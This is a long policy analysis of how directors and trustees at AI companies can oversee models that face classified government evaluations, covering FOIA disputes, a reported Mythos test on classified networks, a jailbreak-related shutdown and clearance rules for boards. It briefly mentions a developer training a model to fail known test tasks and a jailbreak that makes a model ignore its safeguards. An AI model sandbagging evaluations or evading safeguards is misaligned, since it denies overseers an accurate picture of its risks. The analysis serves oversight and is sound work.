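Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports that the group wanted an injunction to stop agencies from withholding unclassified records. The fullest account of the government's answer is a blog post, Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which summarises a 30 October letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the accompanying list of records.

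| Records | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects information that is properly classified under an executive order. Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, in this case a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers privileged material such as internal deliberations and legal advice.

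The claim under Exemption 1 matters most to an overseer. In its September brief, Protect Democracy argued that the framework appeared to be unclassified because officials had reportedly acknowledged this and had disclosed it to private companies. If the whole framework was classified on 4 August, everyone at the companies who read it should have held a clearance. But only some passages may be classified, or officials may have classified the document later, which Executive Order 13526 allows under certain conditions even after someone has requested the document.

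Which of these possibilities is true affects whether a company's directors can read the framework. A director without a clearance cannot lawfully read it if it is classified. If it is unclassified, the other exemptions may still keep it from the public, but they do not prevent a company that already has a copy from showing it to its directors. The company might have promised confidentiality, though such promises often allow disclosure to its own board. A director could resolve most of this uncertainty by asking the general counsel whether the company's copy carries a classification marking.

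The messages about trusted partners raise the same problem. Officials sent them to AI companies, so the companies already have the information. If the messages were classified at the time, officials should have sent them over an approved network to people with clearances. The government says it is withholding the messages because it drew the names from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Those lists presumably came from the AI companies, whose directors can ask for their own company's list.

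The first message is dated 25 June, more than five weeks before the framework. This suggests officials were treating at least one model as covered before they had finished the rules, although they may have applied that label only when they compiled the list of records. According to the letter, unauthorised disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. The phrase falls between the tests for Secret and Top Secret information, so it does not clearly indicate which clearance a reader would need.

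Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. Even if Protect Democracy wins, it will not obtain the benchmark or any company's results, because it did not ask for them.

### Mythos and the government's own networks

In June 2026, a few details of one test of a model on classified systems became public. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) relays an Associated Press report in which an unnamed US official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. Intelligence agencies had used the model to search their own networks for flaws. The official did not say that Mythos had exploited the ones it found.

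Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had made a stronger claim at a hearing on 11 June. He said General Joshua Rudd had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. Breaking into a system requires using a flaw, which is harder than finding one, and "almost all" is a much larger claim than the official made. Warner's account was secondhand, but his source was well placed. Rudd leads the NSA, so he also decides under the order whether a model is covered.

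Neither version gives the number of systems, the amount of human help or anything to compare the result with. If an experienced team of human testers would also have found flaws in these systems within hours, the result is better evidence of the systems' weakness than of Mythos's ability. The agencies probably know whether human testers could have done this, because they test their own networks regularly, but disclosing it would reveal how well those networks are defended. That is a good reason to keep it secret, even if Anthropic's directors asked.

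Directors could conclude that Mythos was dangerous without the classified result. In earlier evaluations, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The UK AI Security Institute judged it substantially more capable at offensive hacking than any model it had previously tested. The classified test might have added evidence on how the model performs against networks that specialists defend, which matters for judging what a hostile state could do with it.

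Anthropic has not disclosed what the test found. The Next Web describes the test as part of Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations, so the company presumably knew that the agencies had the model. But it may have learned little about the results, because the agencies ran the test on their own systems. An Anthropic director who followed the hearing might have heard of the result from Warner before hearing of it from management.

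The NSA also has permission to keep using Mythos on classified networks. It therefore judges models it wants for its own work, and a model that is very good at breaking into computers is both a danger and an asset to it. There is no evidence that this has influenced a decision, but it is a reason for someone else to check the agency's assessments.

### The shutdown of 12 June

The day after Warner's remarks, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive on its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy, the government had never before used its export-control powers to control access to an AI model.

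*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, gives the directive's reported wording, which barred foreign nationals from using the models wherever they were, even if they worked for Anthropic. To ensure compliance, Anthropic shut the models down for all users worldwide. Read literally, the directive would also have barred a director who was a foreign national from using the company's own product.

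The bureau first let an undisclosed group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. The controls had lasted 18 days, or 19 counting both the first and last dates, which is why De Mooy writes of a nineteen-day shutdown.

The Next Web links the directive to a dispute over a reported jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Simula writes that the government cited immediate national security concerns. Neither describes what evidence, if any, officials showed Anthropic, so the company may have received a full transcript, a summary or only the directive.

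How much the directors could check would have depended on the form of the evidence. If officials gave Anthropic the prompts unclassified, its engineers could have tried the jailbreak and shown the board what the model produced. Directors could then have judged whether the safeguards had failed and whether a repair worked. If the concern rested on intelligence, for example that a foreign group was already using the jailbreak, officials could have briefed only employees with clearances. The board would then have had to accept management's word that the threat was serious, and management might have had to rely on the government's word.

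Ninety minutes is too short for most boards to meet, and far too short for anyone to obtain a clearance. Management probably had to decide first and inform the directors afterwards. But the models were offline for more than two weeks, and in that time the directors could have asked for the directive, the correspondence with the bureau and an account of what it would take to restore access. The reason for lifting the controls is as important as the reason for imposing them, because each possible reason would call for a different response from a board. Anthropic may have repaired the safeguards or accepted conditions, or officials may have decided that the danger was smaller than they had thought.

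The directive also affects how freely a company can refuse a review under the order, which Trump had signed ten days earlier. The bureau used a different legal power, so the directive did not contradict the ban on licensing in section 3(c). But a director asked to approve a release without the government's review now knows that officials can have a model taken offline within two hours. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress may want to consider how the suspension affects companies' willingness to comply.

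### Which parts need to be secret

There are strong reasons to keep the test tasks secret. Public tasks can enter a model's training data, and the model can look up their solutions, as OpenAI's deep research did on some public hacking challenges. Either way, its score rises without any gain in ability. A developer that wanted to avoid designation could also train a model to fail known tasks. Publishing tasks based on real government networks or unpatched flaws would help attackers directly.

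A Semafor commentator defends secrecy on strategic grounds. He argues that the scheme's real use is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, which could be valuable for attack and defence and which it would want to keep private anyway. He also doubts that there is much to hide yet, since nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. But he concedes that a wholly secret process inspires little confidence, and notes that regulators do not approve medicines or test cars by secret methods.

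These arguments support a secret benchmark much better than a secret procedure. An attacker gains little from knowing when the 30 days start or whether a company can appeal. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a research group, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". Officials have cited national security and the changing nature of the document as reasons for the secrecy. The second reason would justify publishing a dated version of the framework and replacing it when it changes.

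The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, takes a similar position. Tim Harper of the group told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. On 9 September, the group and Americans for Responsible Innovation led more than two dozen organisations in a letter to Trump. The letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepts that some portions of the framework may have to stay secret, but asks for the release of its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. It also warns that rules known only to the largest companies could put smaller developers at a disadvantage.

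Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares the scheme with bank regulation, where outside auditors have to understand how regulators define a violation. A company director is in much the same position. The director has to know the rules to judge whether management is following them, but does not have to see every test question.

It is harder to decide whether to classify the threshold than the questions or the procedure. De Mooy proposes that the government handle it like export controls, for which it has long published limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company can measure the length of a key itself, but a published rule covering, say, any model that solves 60 per cent of the benchmark would mean nothing to someone who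 could not see the tasks. De Mooy recognises that training compute, the usual measurable substitute, also has weaknesses, since developers can stay just under a compute limit and later training can make a model more capable without exceeding it.

Officials could avoid some of these problems by describing the threshold in words. They could announce, for example, that a model is covered if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. AI companies already publish thresholds of this kind in their own policies, and attackers learn little from them. The description would be too vague to predict every decision, but a director could use it to compare the government's concerns with the company's own tests.

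De Mooy's other proposals would help directors more directly, although they are meant for developers, business customers and members of Congress. She wants each review to end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay while the government gathers more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. The developer would receive written reasons with narrow redactions and could appeal to another authority. The government would also publish yearly figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews.

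The written reasons would be the most useful part for a board. The company would receive them for each model, and even a heavily redacted version would show whether the government objected to the model's abilities, its safeguards or the planned release. A director could learn almost nothing about the company's own model from the yearly figures, but could use them to check whether a long review was exceptional.

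Tech Policy Press, which published the essay, has a stake in the dispute. Its chief executive supported Protect Democracy's motion with the *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (2026). This does not weaken De Mooy's arguments, because they rest mainly on the text of the order and on public events.

### Assessors with clearances

Mingyan Liu proposes an independent check that would leave the benchmark classified. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), she objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider has both the expertise and the position to catch a mistake. She wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These institutions, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute,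 do research for the government under long-term agreements. Agencies with cleared staff would still make the final decision.

The centres would be well suited to the technical work. They already have secure facilities, specialists in AI and cybersecurity, and contracts with the Defense Department, so Liu considers the extra cost and time manageable. Their agreements restrict outside work, which means they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The order may already permit the idea, since section 3(a) allows the agencies to share assessments with researchers.

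Their independence from the government is much weaker. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays them for other work. A centre that repeatedly contradicted the NSA might worry about its next contract. Liu counts the centres' working relationships with the agencies as an advantage. These relationships do help with access and speed, but they also make it harder for the centres to criticise the agencies. A partial remedy would be to let another body, such as Congress's audit office, select the assessors or receive their reports.

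Liu models the arrangement on FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services. FedRAMP's security requirements are public, so a cloud company knows what an assessor will check and can challenge a finding. Under a classified benchmark, the developer would face a second set of experts applying a standard it still could not see. The assessors might well catch a badly designed task or a grading error, but the developer could not tell whether they had.

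The time limit could also be a problem. An assessor would have to repeat at least some of the tests within the same 30 days, or the review would have to be extended, which the companies would resist. Checking a sample of the NSA's results might be enough to find serious errors, and would take less time than rerunning the whole benchmark.

Liu's second proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. A director without a clearance could use these criteria to check, for example, whether management had proposed its largest customers rather than the hospitals and utilities that most needed the model.

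The assessors would help an uncleared director only if they could also issue an unclassified statement. They could state that they had repeated part of the test, and say whether they agreed with the designation and whether the company had received the findings it needed to improve its safeguards. The statement would not need to include a score or describe a task. A director who learned that the assessors disagreed with the NSA would still not know who was right, but could ask management to delay the release until the two resolved their disagreement.

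## What overseers at Anthropic and OpenAI can see

Anthropic sends its directors and trustees the company's own assessment of its most serious risks, but usually after management has decided what to do about them. At OpenAI, a board committee can hold back a model. Both companies have recruited former national security officials as overseers, but neither company's safety policy describes how a classified finding would reach them. An overseer may therefore learn only that the government found no cause for concern, which is less reassuring the more often the test misses a dangerous model.

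### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, relies on Risk Reports, which cover all the company's public models and some internal ones. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Its specialists draft the report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. After approving the report, they promptly send it, their decisions and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

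The criticism may be the most useful part for a director because it shows where the company's own experts disagreed, but directors receive it after the decision. The policy does not limit the board's authority under company law, so directors could insist on seeing a report before management approves it.

The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves in one case, when a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is an argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks that other developers' models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the condition in the earlier version 3.0 more broadly, as a decision based partly on such an argument. Under either description, a classified warning from an agency that a model was dangerous would not trigger the requirement. Management could still decide alone, provided it did not rely heavily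 on a comparison with competitors.

Risk Reports also follow a separate timetable from releases. Anthropic promises that when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it will publish an analysis of the new model's risks. It does not promise to give the board this analysis first, so under the policy alone a director could read it on the same day as the public.

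On 30 November 2026, Anthropic stopped general releases of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay and said it was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Management can take such a step without the overseers' approval. Anthropic had said in version 3.1 of the policy that it may pause even when no rule requires it. It is unclear what part the board or the Trust played in the November decision, or whether any classified finding contributed to it.

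### The subjects a Risk Report must cover

The policy requires Risk Reports to cover at least the four dangers covered in the February 2026 report: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. It does not require them to cover nuclear weapons or hacking, the two subjects on which the government's use of classified tests is best documented.

As a result, Anthropic promises its overseers the most information on subjects where it can do much of the testing itself. The list is a minimum, so the company can include other risks. The threshold for automated research mentions weapons development as a possible field, but for now the company evaluates only the automation of AI research.

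Anthropic's internal expertise has a similar gap. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company names the teams that evaluated the model for its capability report as Bio, Cyber and Takeoff Intel (which deals with automated research), but names no nuclear team. A director who wanted a second opinion on the NNSA's findings from inside the company would have to ask whether anyone there was qualified to give one.

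### What an unredacted report can leave out

Anthropic publishes a redacted version of each Risk Report. It says it removes material mainly for reasons of legal obligation, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The legal obligations include "national security restrictions", which would cover classified information, but Anthropic's policy does not mention classified findings or set a procedure for telling the board about them.

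Different readers receive different versions:

| Reader | What the policy promises |
|---|---|
| Board and Trust | The underlying report, management's decisions and the internal criticism |
| At least 200 employees | The final report without redactions |
| All "regular-clearance" staff | A version with minimal redactions |
| Outside reviewers, when Anthropic uses them | The report, with redactions only where the law or the company's legal rights require them |
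| The public | A redacted version that discloses each redaction and, where possible, gives a brief reason |

Anthropic does not define "regular-clearance", but the term almost certainly refers to a level of access inside the company. In its 2024 plans for stronger security, Anthropic proposed "multiple clearance levels" to control which employees could see sensitive material such as training techniques. An employee with such a clearance may be allowed to read trade secrets but not government secrets.

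The promise to the 200 employees suggests that even the full report contains no classified findings. To include one, Anthropic would need every recipient to have the right government clearance and a need to know, and 200 employees probably don't all need to know a nuclear test result. Anthropic would more likely leave the finding out or put it in a separate document that only a few people could read.

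In either case, a director could receive an "unredacted" report that never contained the most serious evidence about a model. Anthropic's promise to disclose each redaction would not reveal the omission, since it applies to passages removed for the public version. A director could ask management whether the people who wrote the report knew of relevant government findings that they could not include. Management could probably answer yes or no without revealing the findings, although the existence of a particular test might itself be classified.

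In the table of contents of its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic replaces the title of one appendix with "Appendix redacted". The appendices on either side deal with protection levels and the security of model weights, so the redacted one may well describe security measures. A director who has the full version can check this guess.

Version 3.4 also narrowed access to the unredacted report inside the company. Previously, all regular-clearance staff were to receive it. Anthropic explains that some information may matter to the risk assessment but be too sensitive to share with such a large and growing group. The change makes a leak less likely, but it also leaves fewer employees who could notice that a report omits something important and raise it with the board.

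### What outside reviewers see

Anthropic is working towards regular public reviews of its Risk Reports by outside experts, but its policy requires a review only when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the company's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report meets this definition.

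Neither condition suits classified evidence well. The first might not hold, because a model could give dangerous help with a nuclear weapon long before it could replace Anthropic's researchers. The second would not hold if the report had never included the finding, because there would be no redaction to assess.

Since version 3.2, of April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review whether or not these conditions hold. The review can be public or private and can cover all or part of the report. The Trust also approves the choice of reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic and should have reason to be candid. They receive the report within a week after it is submitted to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

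These are substantial rights, and a reviewer with relevant experience could catch errors that part-time trustees would miss. But the law would still require Anthropic to withhold classified passages from an uncleared reviewer. The reviewer is supposed to judge whether the redactions are justified and whether they affect any disagreement with the company, and would have to do this for classified passages without reading them.

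The policy lets Anthropic divide a report among several reviewers by expertise, as long as at least one assesses each part. The company could therefore give a classified annex to a reviewer cleared by an agency to read it. That reviewer could publish only as much of their judgement as the government allowed, and the policy also forbids reviewers to disclose confidential national security matters. Still, if the board were told that a qualified outsider had read the annex and agreed with management, it would not have to rely on management's word alone.

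Anthropic also plans to host embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within the company. The commentator thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic will do this unilaterally but wants the rest of its proposal for pacing AI development to apply across the industry. Embedded evaluators may learn a great deal about the company's models and tests, but working there would not entitle them to see results held by the NNSA or the NSA.

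### Anthropic's board committee, Trust and advisory council

When Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, it disclosed that its board has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Narasimhan's experience should help with biological risk, but his job would also interest a clearance investigator because Novartis is Swiss. Liddell has worked near the top of government but has not had a career in weapons or intelligence.

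The Trust is separate from the board and holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a majority of the directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its structure is meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the Trust can remove the directors it elects but cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. A trustee alarmed by a Risk Report could ask for an outside review or press the board to act, but replacing directors would be a slow way to stop a release planned for the following week.

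Thezvi is sceptical about how much the Trust could do. He reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The policy still requires Anthropic to brief the trustees regularly on model training, capability evaluations, safeguards and risk analyses. Those briefings could include the NNSA's high-level metrics if the metrics are unclassified.

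The trustees can also speak publicly. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the Trust. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes of the company's progress that she "wouldn’t expect anyone to take that on faith". In future commentaries, the trustees could state whether they had received any account of the government's tests. The public would then learn something about the quality of the oversight without learning any test results.

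Anthropic's national security advisory council has the fewest rights. The company set it up in August 2025 with former senators and former senior defence, intelligence and energy officials. The scaling policy gives the council no role, so its members have no guaranteed access to a Risk Report and no say in a release. They may understand the government's tests better than most directors do, but the board has to ask for their help if it wants it.

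### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's overseers have a clearer power to delay a release. In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The company said management would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

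The committee kept this power when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The company agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee would belong to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and could require safety measures in the commercial company, including halting a release. The committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own release conditions. Kolter does not sit on the commercial company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receive its information.

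The April 2025 Preparedness Framework also gives the committee the right to demand reports and review management's decisions on safeguards. Management makes these decisions after advice from an internal group, and the board can reverse them. The framework cites secrecy as an obstacle to studying nuclear risk, but it has no provision for when an agency has a classified finding about one of OpenAI's models. The planned rewrite could add one.

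The committee can delay a release even if its members lack clearances. If management says it is not allowed to describe the result of a completed classified government review, the committee could block the release until the agency supplies an unclassified summary. This would put pressure on management, and perhaps on the agency if it wanted to use the model. The agency could still refuse, so the committee might eventually have to choose between delaying the release indefinitely and allowing it without a summary.

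Anthropic's board could probably do the same under its general authority, but the company's policy does not describe a comparable step. OpenAI's committee has an advantage because it would be using an announced power and would not have to improvise one while management waited.

### Former officials

Richard Fontaine has the most national security experience of the trustees Anthropic has introduced. When the Trust appointed him, Anthropic said he had worked at the National Security Council, in the State Department and on Capitol Hill, and had served four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. He also heads the Center for a New American Security, a research institute. Another appointee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has experience in law, governance and international affairs, according to Anthropic. Ben Bernanke, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July, is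 an economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve.

One example at OpenAI is Paul Nakasone, a retired general who joined the board and its safety committee in 2024. He had led the NSA and US Cyber Command until earlier that year, and the office he held now judges OpenAI's models.

None of this shows that either man can see classified evaluation results. It is unclear whether they hold active clearances, and Nakasone's need to know the NSA's secrets ended when he left the agency.

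Former officials' experience is still valuable without access to classified evaluations. Nakasone knows how the NSA assesses threats and how cautiously it words its conclusions, so he could notice that a summary covered only the released version of a model, or that a phrase like "no significant concern" sounded weaker than the agency's usual language. A former official might also know whom to ask for an unclassified summary and which requests the agency would consider reasonable.

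If an agency did brief Nakasone, he could not pass the result on to uncleared colleagues. Even his vote could reveal it. If the other members knew he had read the result and he suddenly opposed a release he had previously supported, they would have good reason to infer that the result was bad. He might have to ask the agency in advance what he could say, or agree on wording that did not reveal the finding. His colleagues would then have to decide how far to follow him without hearing his reasons, a problem that cleared committees in other industries also face.

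### The White House accord

Anthropic and OpenAI were among the six companies that signed a voluntary accord with no legal force at the White House on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to review the companies' compliance. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's safety and risk committee are natural candidates for the committee role, though the companies could choose other directors.

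It is unclear whether the accord deals with security clearances, but signing it would not give an auditor or director a clearance. An uncleared auditor could check whether the company submitted a model for testing, kept to the agreed dates and recorded the government's advice, but not whether management correctly understood a classified warning or responded to it adequately.

The accord could still help if the auditor reports missing evidence as a finding. For example, the auditor might report that the company followed its procedure in nine reviews, but that the tenth couldn't be assessed because the result was classified. The board committee would then know where it was relying on management. If the auditor only certified the procedure as sound, the committee might think someone had checked the result as well.

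### Is the verdict enough?

An overseer can vote on a release without knowing how to build a bomb. But a simple calculation shows that the overseer needs more from a classified evaluation than its verdict.

The following figures are invented. Suppose that, before any test, a new model has a 10 per cent chance of giving an attacker serious uplift, and that the test raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of safe models. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test raises no alarm on 855 of the safe ones.

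If the test catches 90 per cent of the 100 dangerous models, the other 10 pass. In total, 865 models then receive the verdict "no concern found", and about 1.2 per cent of them are dangerous. If the test catches only 30 per cent, 70 dangerous models pass, and about 7.6 per cent of the models that pass are dangerous.

| Dangerous models the test catches | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
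|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| 60% | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| 30% | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |
| 5% | 95 | 855 | 10% |

In the last row, the test flags dangerous and safe models equally often, so its verdict carries no information and the risk stays at 10 per cent. A board willing to accept a 2 per cent risk should approve the release in the first row and refuse it in the others. But the verdict would be worded the same in every row, so an overseer who doesn't know the catch rate cannot tell which row applies.

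The problem grows as models improve. If the chance of serious uplift is 30 per cent before testing, a verdict of "no concern" lowers it to about 4 per cent with the better test but only to about 24 per cent with the weaker one. A director who was rightly reassured by a verdict on last year's model could be wrong to accept the same verdict from the same test on a much more capable model.

The catch rate matters less for a warning than for a reassuring verdict. If a model initially has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, a verdict of "serious concern" raises that chance to about 67 per cent when the test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models, and to 40 per cent when it catches 30 per cent. Either figure is a strong reason to stop and investigate. An overseer who knows little about the test can therefore act on a warning, but would need to know much more to rely on a reassuring verdict.

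Overseers usually have some idea which test was used, because they know which agency ran it, and the agency's reputation is evidence about the catch rate. Suppose a director thinks it 80 per cent likely that the agency uses the better test and 20 per cent likely that it uses the weaker one. The average catch rate is then 78 per cent, and the risk remaining after the verdict is about 2.5 per cent. A director with no idea which test was used might give each an even chance and put the remaining risk at 4.5 per cent. Trust in the agency can therefore make a real difference to a decision.

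The known scope of a test is also evidence, and often better evidence. A test of a version without safeguards counts for more than a test of the released one, and a year of work by weapons specialists should find more than a week of questions. Management can probably tell the board which version it supplied, for how long and to whom. It can also pass on the agency's exact words where these are unclassified. The exact words are useful because management might shorten a much more cautious statement to "no concern found".

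Reputation is a limited substitute for the catch rate. The NNSA earned its reputation through its knowledge of nuclear weapons, and finding hidden abilities in a language model is a separate and much newer skill. People also usually judge a tester's reliability by comparing its past verdicts with what happened later. With classified tests for rare catastrophes, outsiders see few of the verdicts and almost none of the outcomes. An agency could miss many dangerous models for years before anyone outside it had reason to doubt its work.

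The agency could supply some of the missing evidence. On a secure network, it could train several models on sensitive material, mix them with ordinary ones, and have testers examine them all without knowing which were which. It could then publish the share of the specially trained models that the testers caught. The figure would be imperfect, because a model trained on sensitive material might be easier to catch than one that worked out the same facts from public sources. But publishing the figure would reveal none of the test questions, and an uncleared director could use it to judge how far to rely on a verdict.

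## How boards outside AI handle classified work

Defence contractors often have secret programmes that some of their directors are not allowed to read about. Federal rules require a few senior managers to hold security clearances, and a board can formally exclude other people from classified information. Lockheed Martin and Boeing also have committees of cleared directors who review secret work for the whole board. These arrangements are designed for companies that need classified information to do government work, and an AI company may have no such need when an agency tests its model. Even overseers with access can struggle to judge what they hear. In 2012, a US advisory board reversed its advice on two bird flu papers after a classified briefing, although its members could not examine the evidence presented.

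### Required clearances and exclusion resolutions

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.7 Procedures*, a company with a facility clearance needs cleared people in three posts. The senior management official is accountable for the whole facility and cannot delegate that accountability. The facility security officer directs the protection of classified information, and a third official runs the programme against insider threats, such as an employee who steals documents. One person may hold more than one of these posts. Each holder must be cleared to the same level as the company, so a company approved for Top Secret work needs a senior management official cleared for Top Secret.

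The senior management official must also stay fully informed about the facility's classified operations and make decisions based on classified threat reports. Every contractor therefore has at least one senior manager who is supposed to understand its classified work. The rule does not require any board member to understand that work.

The company must list its other "key management personnel", which includes majority owners and anyone with direct or indirect authority to influence or decide matters affecting its management or operations. Most directors fit that description. For each person listed, the agency that supervises the company's security can either require a clearance or allow the company to exclude them from classified information.

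A board excludes someone from classified information by passing a resolution in prescribed words. The resolution affirms that the named person does not need the classified information the company receives, will not see any of it, and "can be effectively and formally excluded" from it. It also affirms that the person's position would not enable them to adversely affect the company's policies or practices in performing classified contracts. A second version excludes someone only from Secret or Top Secret information and leaves the lower levels open. The board documents its decision and sends a copy to the Pentagon's security agency, DCSA. The agency's *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2020) includes model resolutions for directors, officers and parent organisations, which suggests that exclusions are routine.

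An excluded director keeps a seat and a vote but loses access to classified documents, and the board has declared that the director doesn't need the information and cannot harm the classified work. This is easier to affirm about a director who joined for their knowledge of accounting than about a member of an AI company's safety committee who can stop a release. Stopping a model that the Pentagon was waiting to use on a classified network could disrupt a classified contract. The company might answer that the committee decides only on the commercial product, but the prescribed wording does not settle whether that would be enough.

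Excluded directors should still learn something about how well the company protects its secrets. The senior management official must certify every year that the company has inspected its own security programme and briefed the other key management personnel on the results. The rule makes no exception for excluded people, who would presumably receive an unclassified version. The inspection covers matters such as training, computer systems and document handling, so the briefing would not tell directors what the secrets are.

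A temporary exclusion is available when circumstances change, for example when a new chief executive is still waiting for a clearance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires that a cleared employee be able to carry out the excluded person's security duties in the meantime. The security officer and the insider threat official cannot be temporarily excluded. The wording for a temporary exclusion omits the statement about adverse influence, which makes sense because a company could not credibly claim that its chief executive has no influence over its contracts.

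These rules probably apply to at least one AI developer already. Anthropic stated in its lawsuit that the Defense Department had approved a facility clearance for it. If so, the company should have cleared officials in the three posts, and each director on its list of key management personnel should either hold a clearance or appear in an exclusion resolution. The members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust might be on the list too, because their power to elect a majority of the directors looks like indirect authority over management. An exclusion resolution would contain nothing secret, and a director could use it to check which colleagues could lawfully receive a classified briefing, which can't be determined from their careers as former officials.

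### Nuclear information

A board with some directors cleared for defence work may still have nobody who can read a nuclear finding, because an ordinary Secret clearance does not cover Secret Restricted Data. The Energy Department decides who gets access under a separate regulation, *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2016).

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear power, has its own version of the exclusion rule. Under *§ 95.18 Key personnel* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the senior management official and the security officer must always hold clearances, and other key managers must either receive an access authorization or accept exclusion. The section lists trustees among the people a board can exclude by name. The commission has no known part in the tests of Claude, so its rule would not govern them, but the mention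 of trustees shows that regulators have considered overseers who sit outside an ordinary board.

Foreign investment can add another delay. When a company is under foreign ownership or influence, the government may have to determine that giving it the most sensitive kinds of information serves the national interest. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, the company can have access to some categories as soon as that decision is made. For others, including Restricted Data, the agency that controls the information must also agree, which takes longer.

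### Committees of cleared directors

Excluding directors who lack clearances lets the government keep secrets from people who don't need them, but it leaves the company with a board that cannot fully oversee part of its business. Some contractors therefore give oversight of that part to a committee.

Lockheed Martin's *Classified Business and Security Committee Charter* (2026), last amended on 9 October, requires the committee to have at least three directors who are independent of management and hold the appropriate clearances. At least one must also sit on the audit committee, presumably because losses on classified programmes must still appear in the company's accounts. Heather Wilson chairs the four-member Classified Business and Security Committee.

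The committee's members review the strategy, operations and finances of classified business with management and, where appropriate, with the company's lawyers, internal auditors and independent auditors. They look at supplier security, the results of government inspections, and any problem on a key secret programme that could cause a material loss. Under the charter, their review also covers the effect of artificial intelligence and other new technologies on classified programmes. The committee can investigate anything within its remit and must meet without management present.

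Boeing has had a similar body for years. Boeing's *Special Programs Committee Charter* (2024) requires every member to have a clearance, and lets the committee operate with fewer than three members if too few willing directors have one. This is useful because the board cannot control how long the government takes to grant clearances. Boeing's 2026 proxy statement, an annual filing for shareholders, lists four of the 12 directors as members. Two are retired officers, Admiral John Richardson and Lieutenant General Stayce Harris. The other two, David Joyce and Steven Mollenkopf, came from GE Aviation and the chip company Qualcomm, so a contractor does not have to rely only on former officials for such a committee.

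Cubic is less strict. Its *Classified Business Oversight Committee* charter says only that clearances "may be necessary or desirable", and it allows up to a third of the members to be executives.

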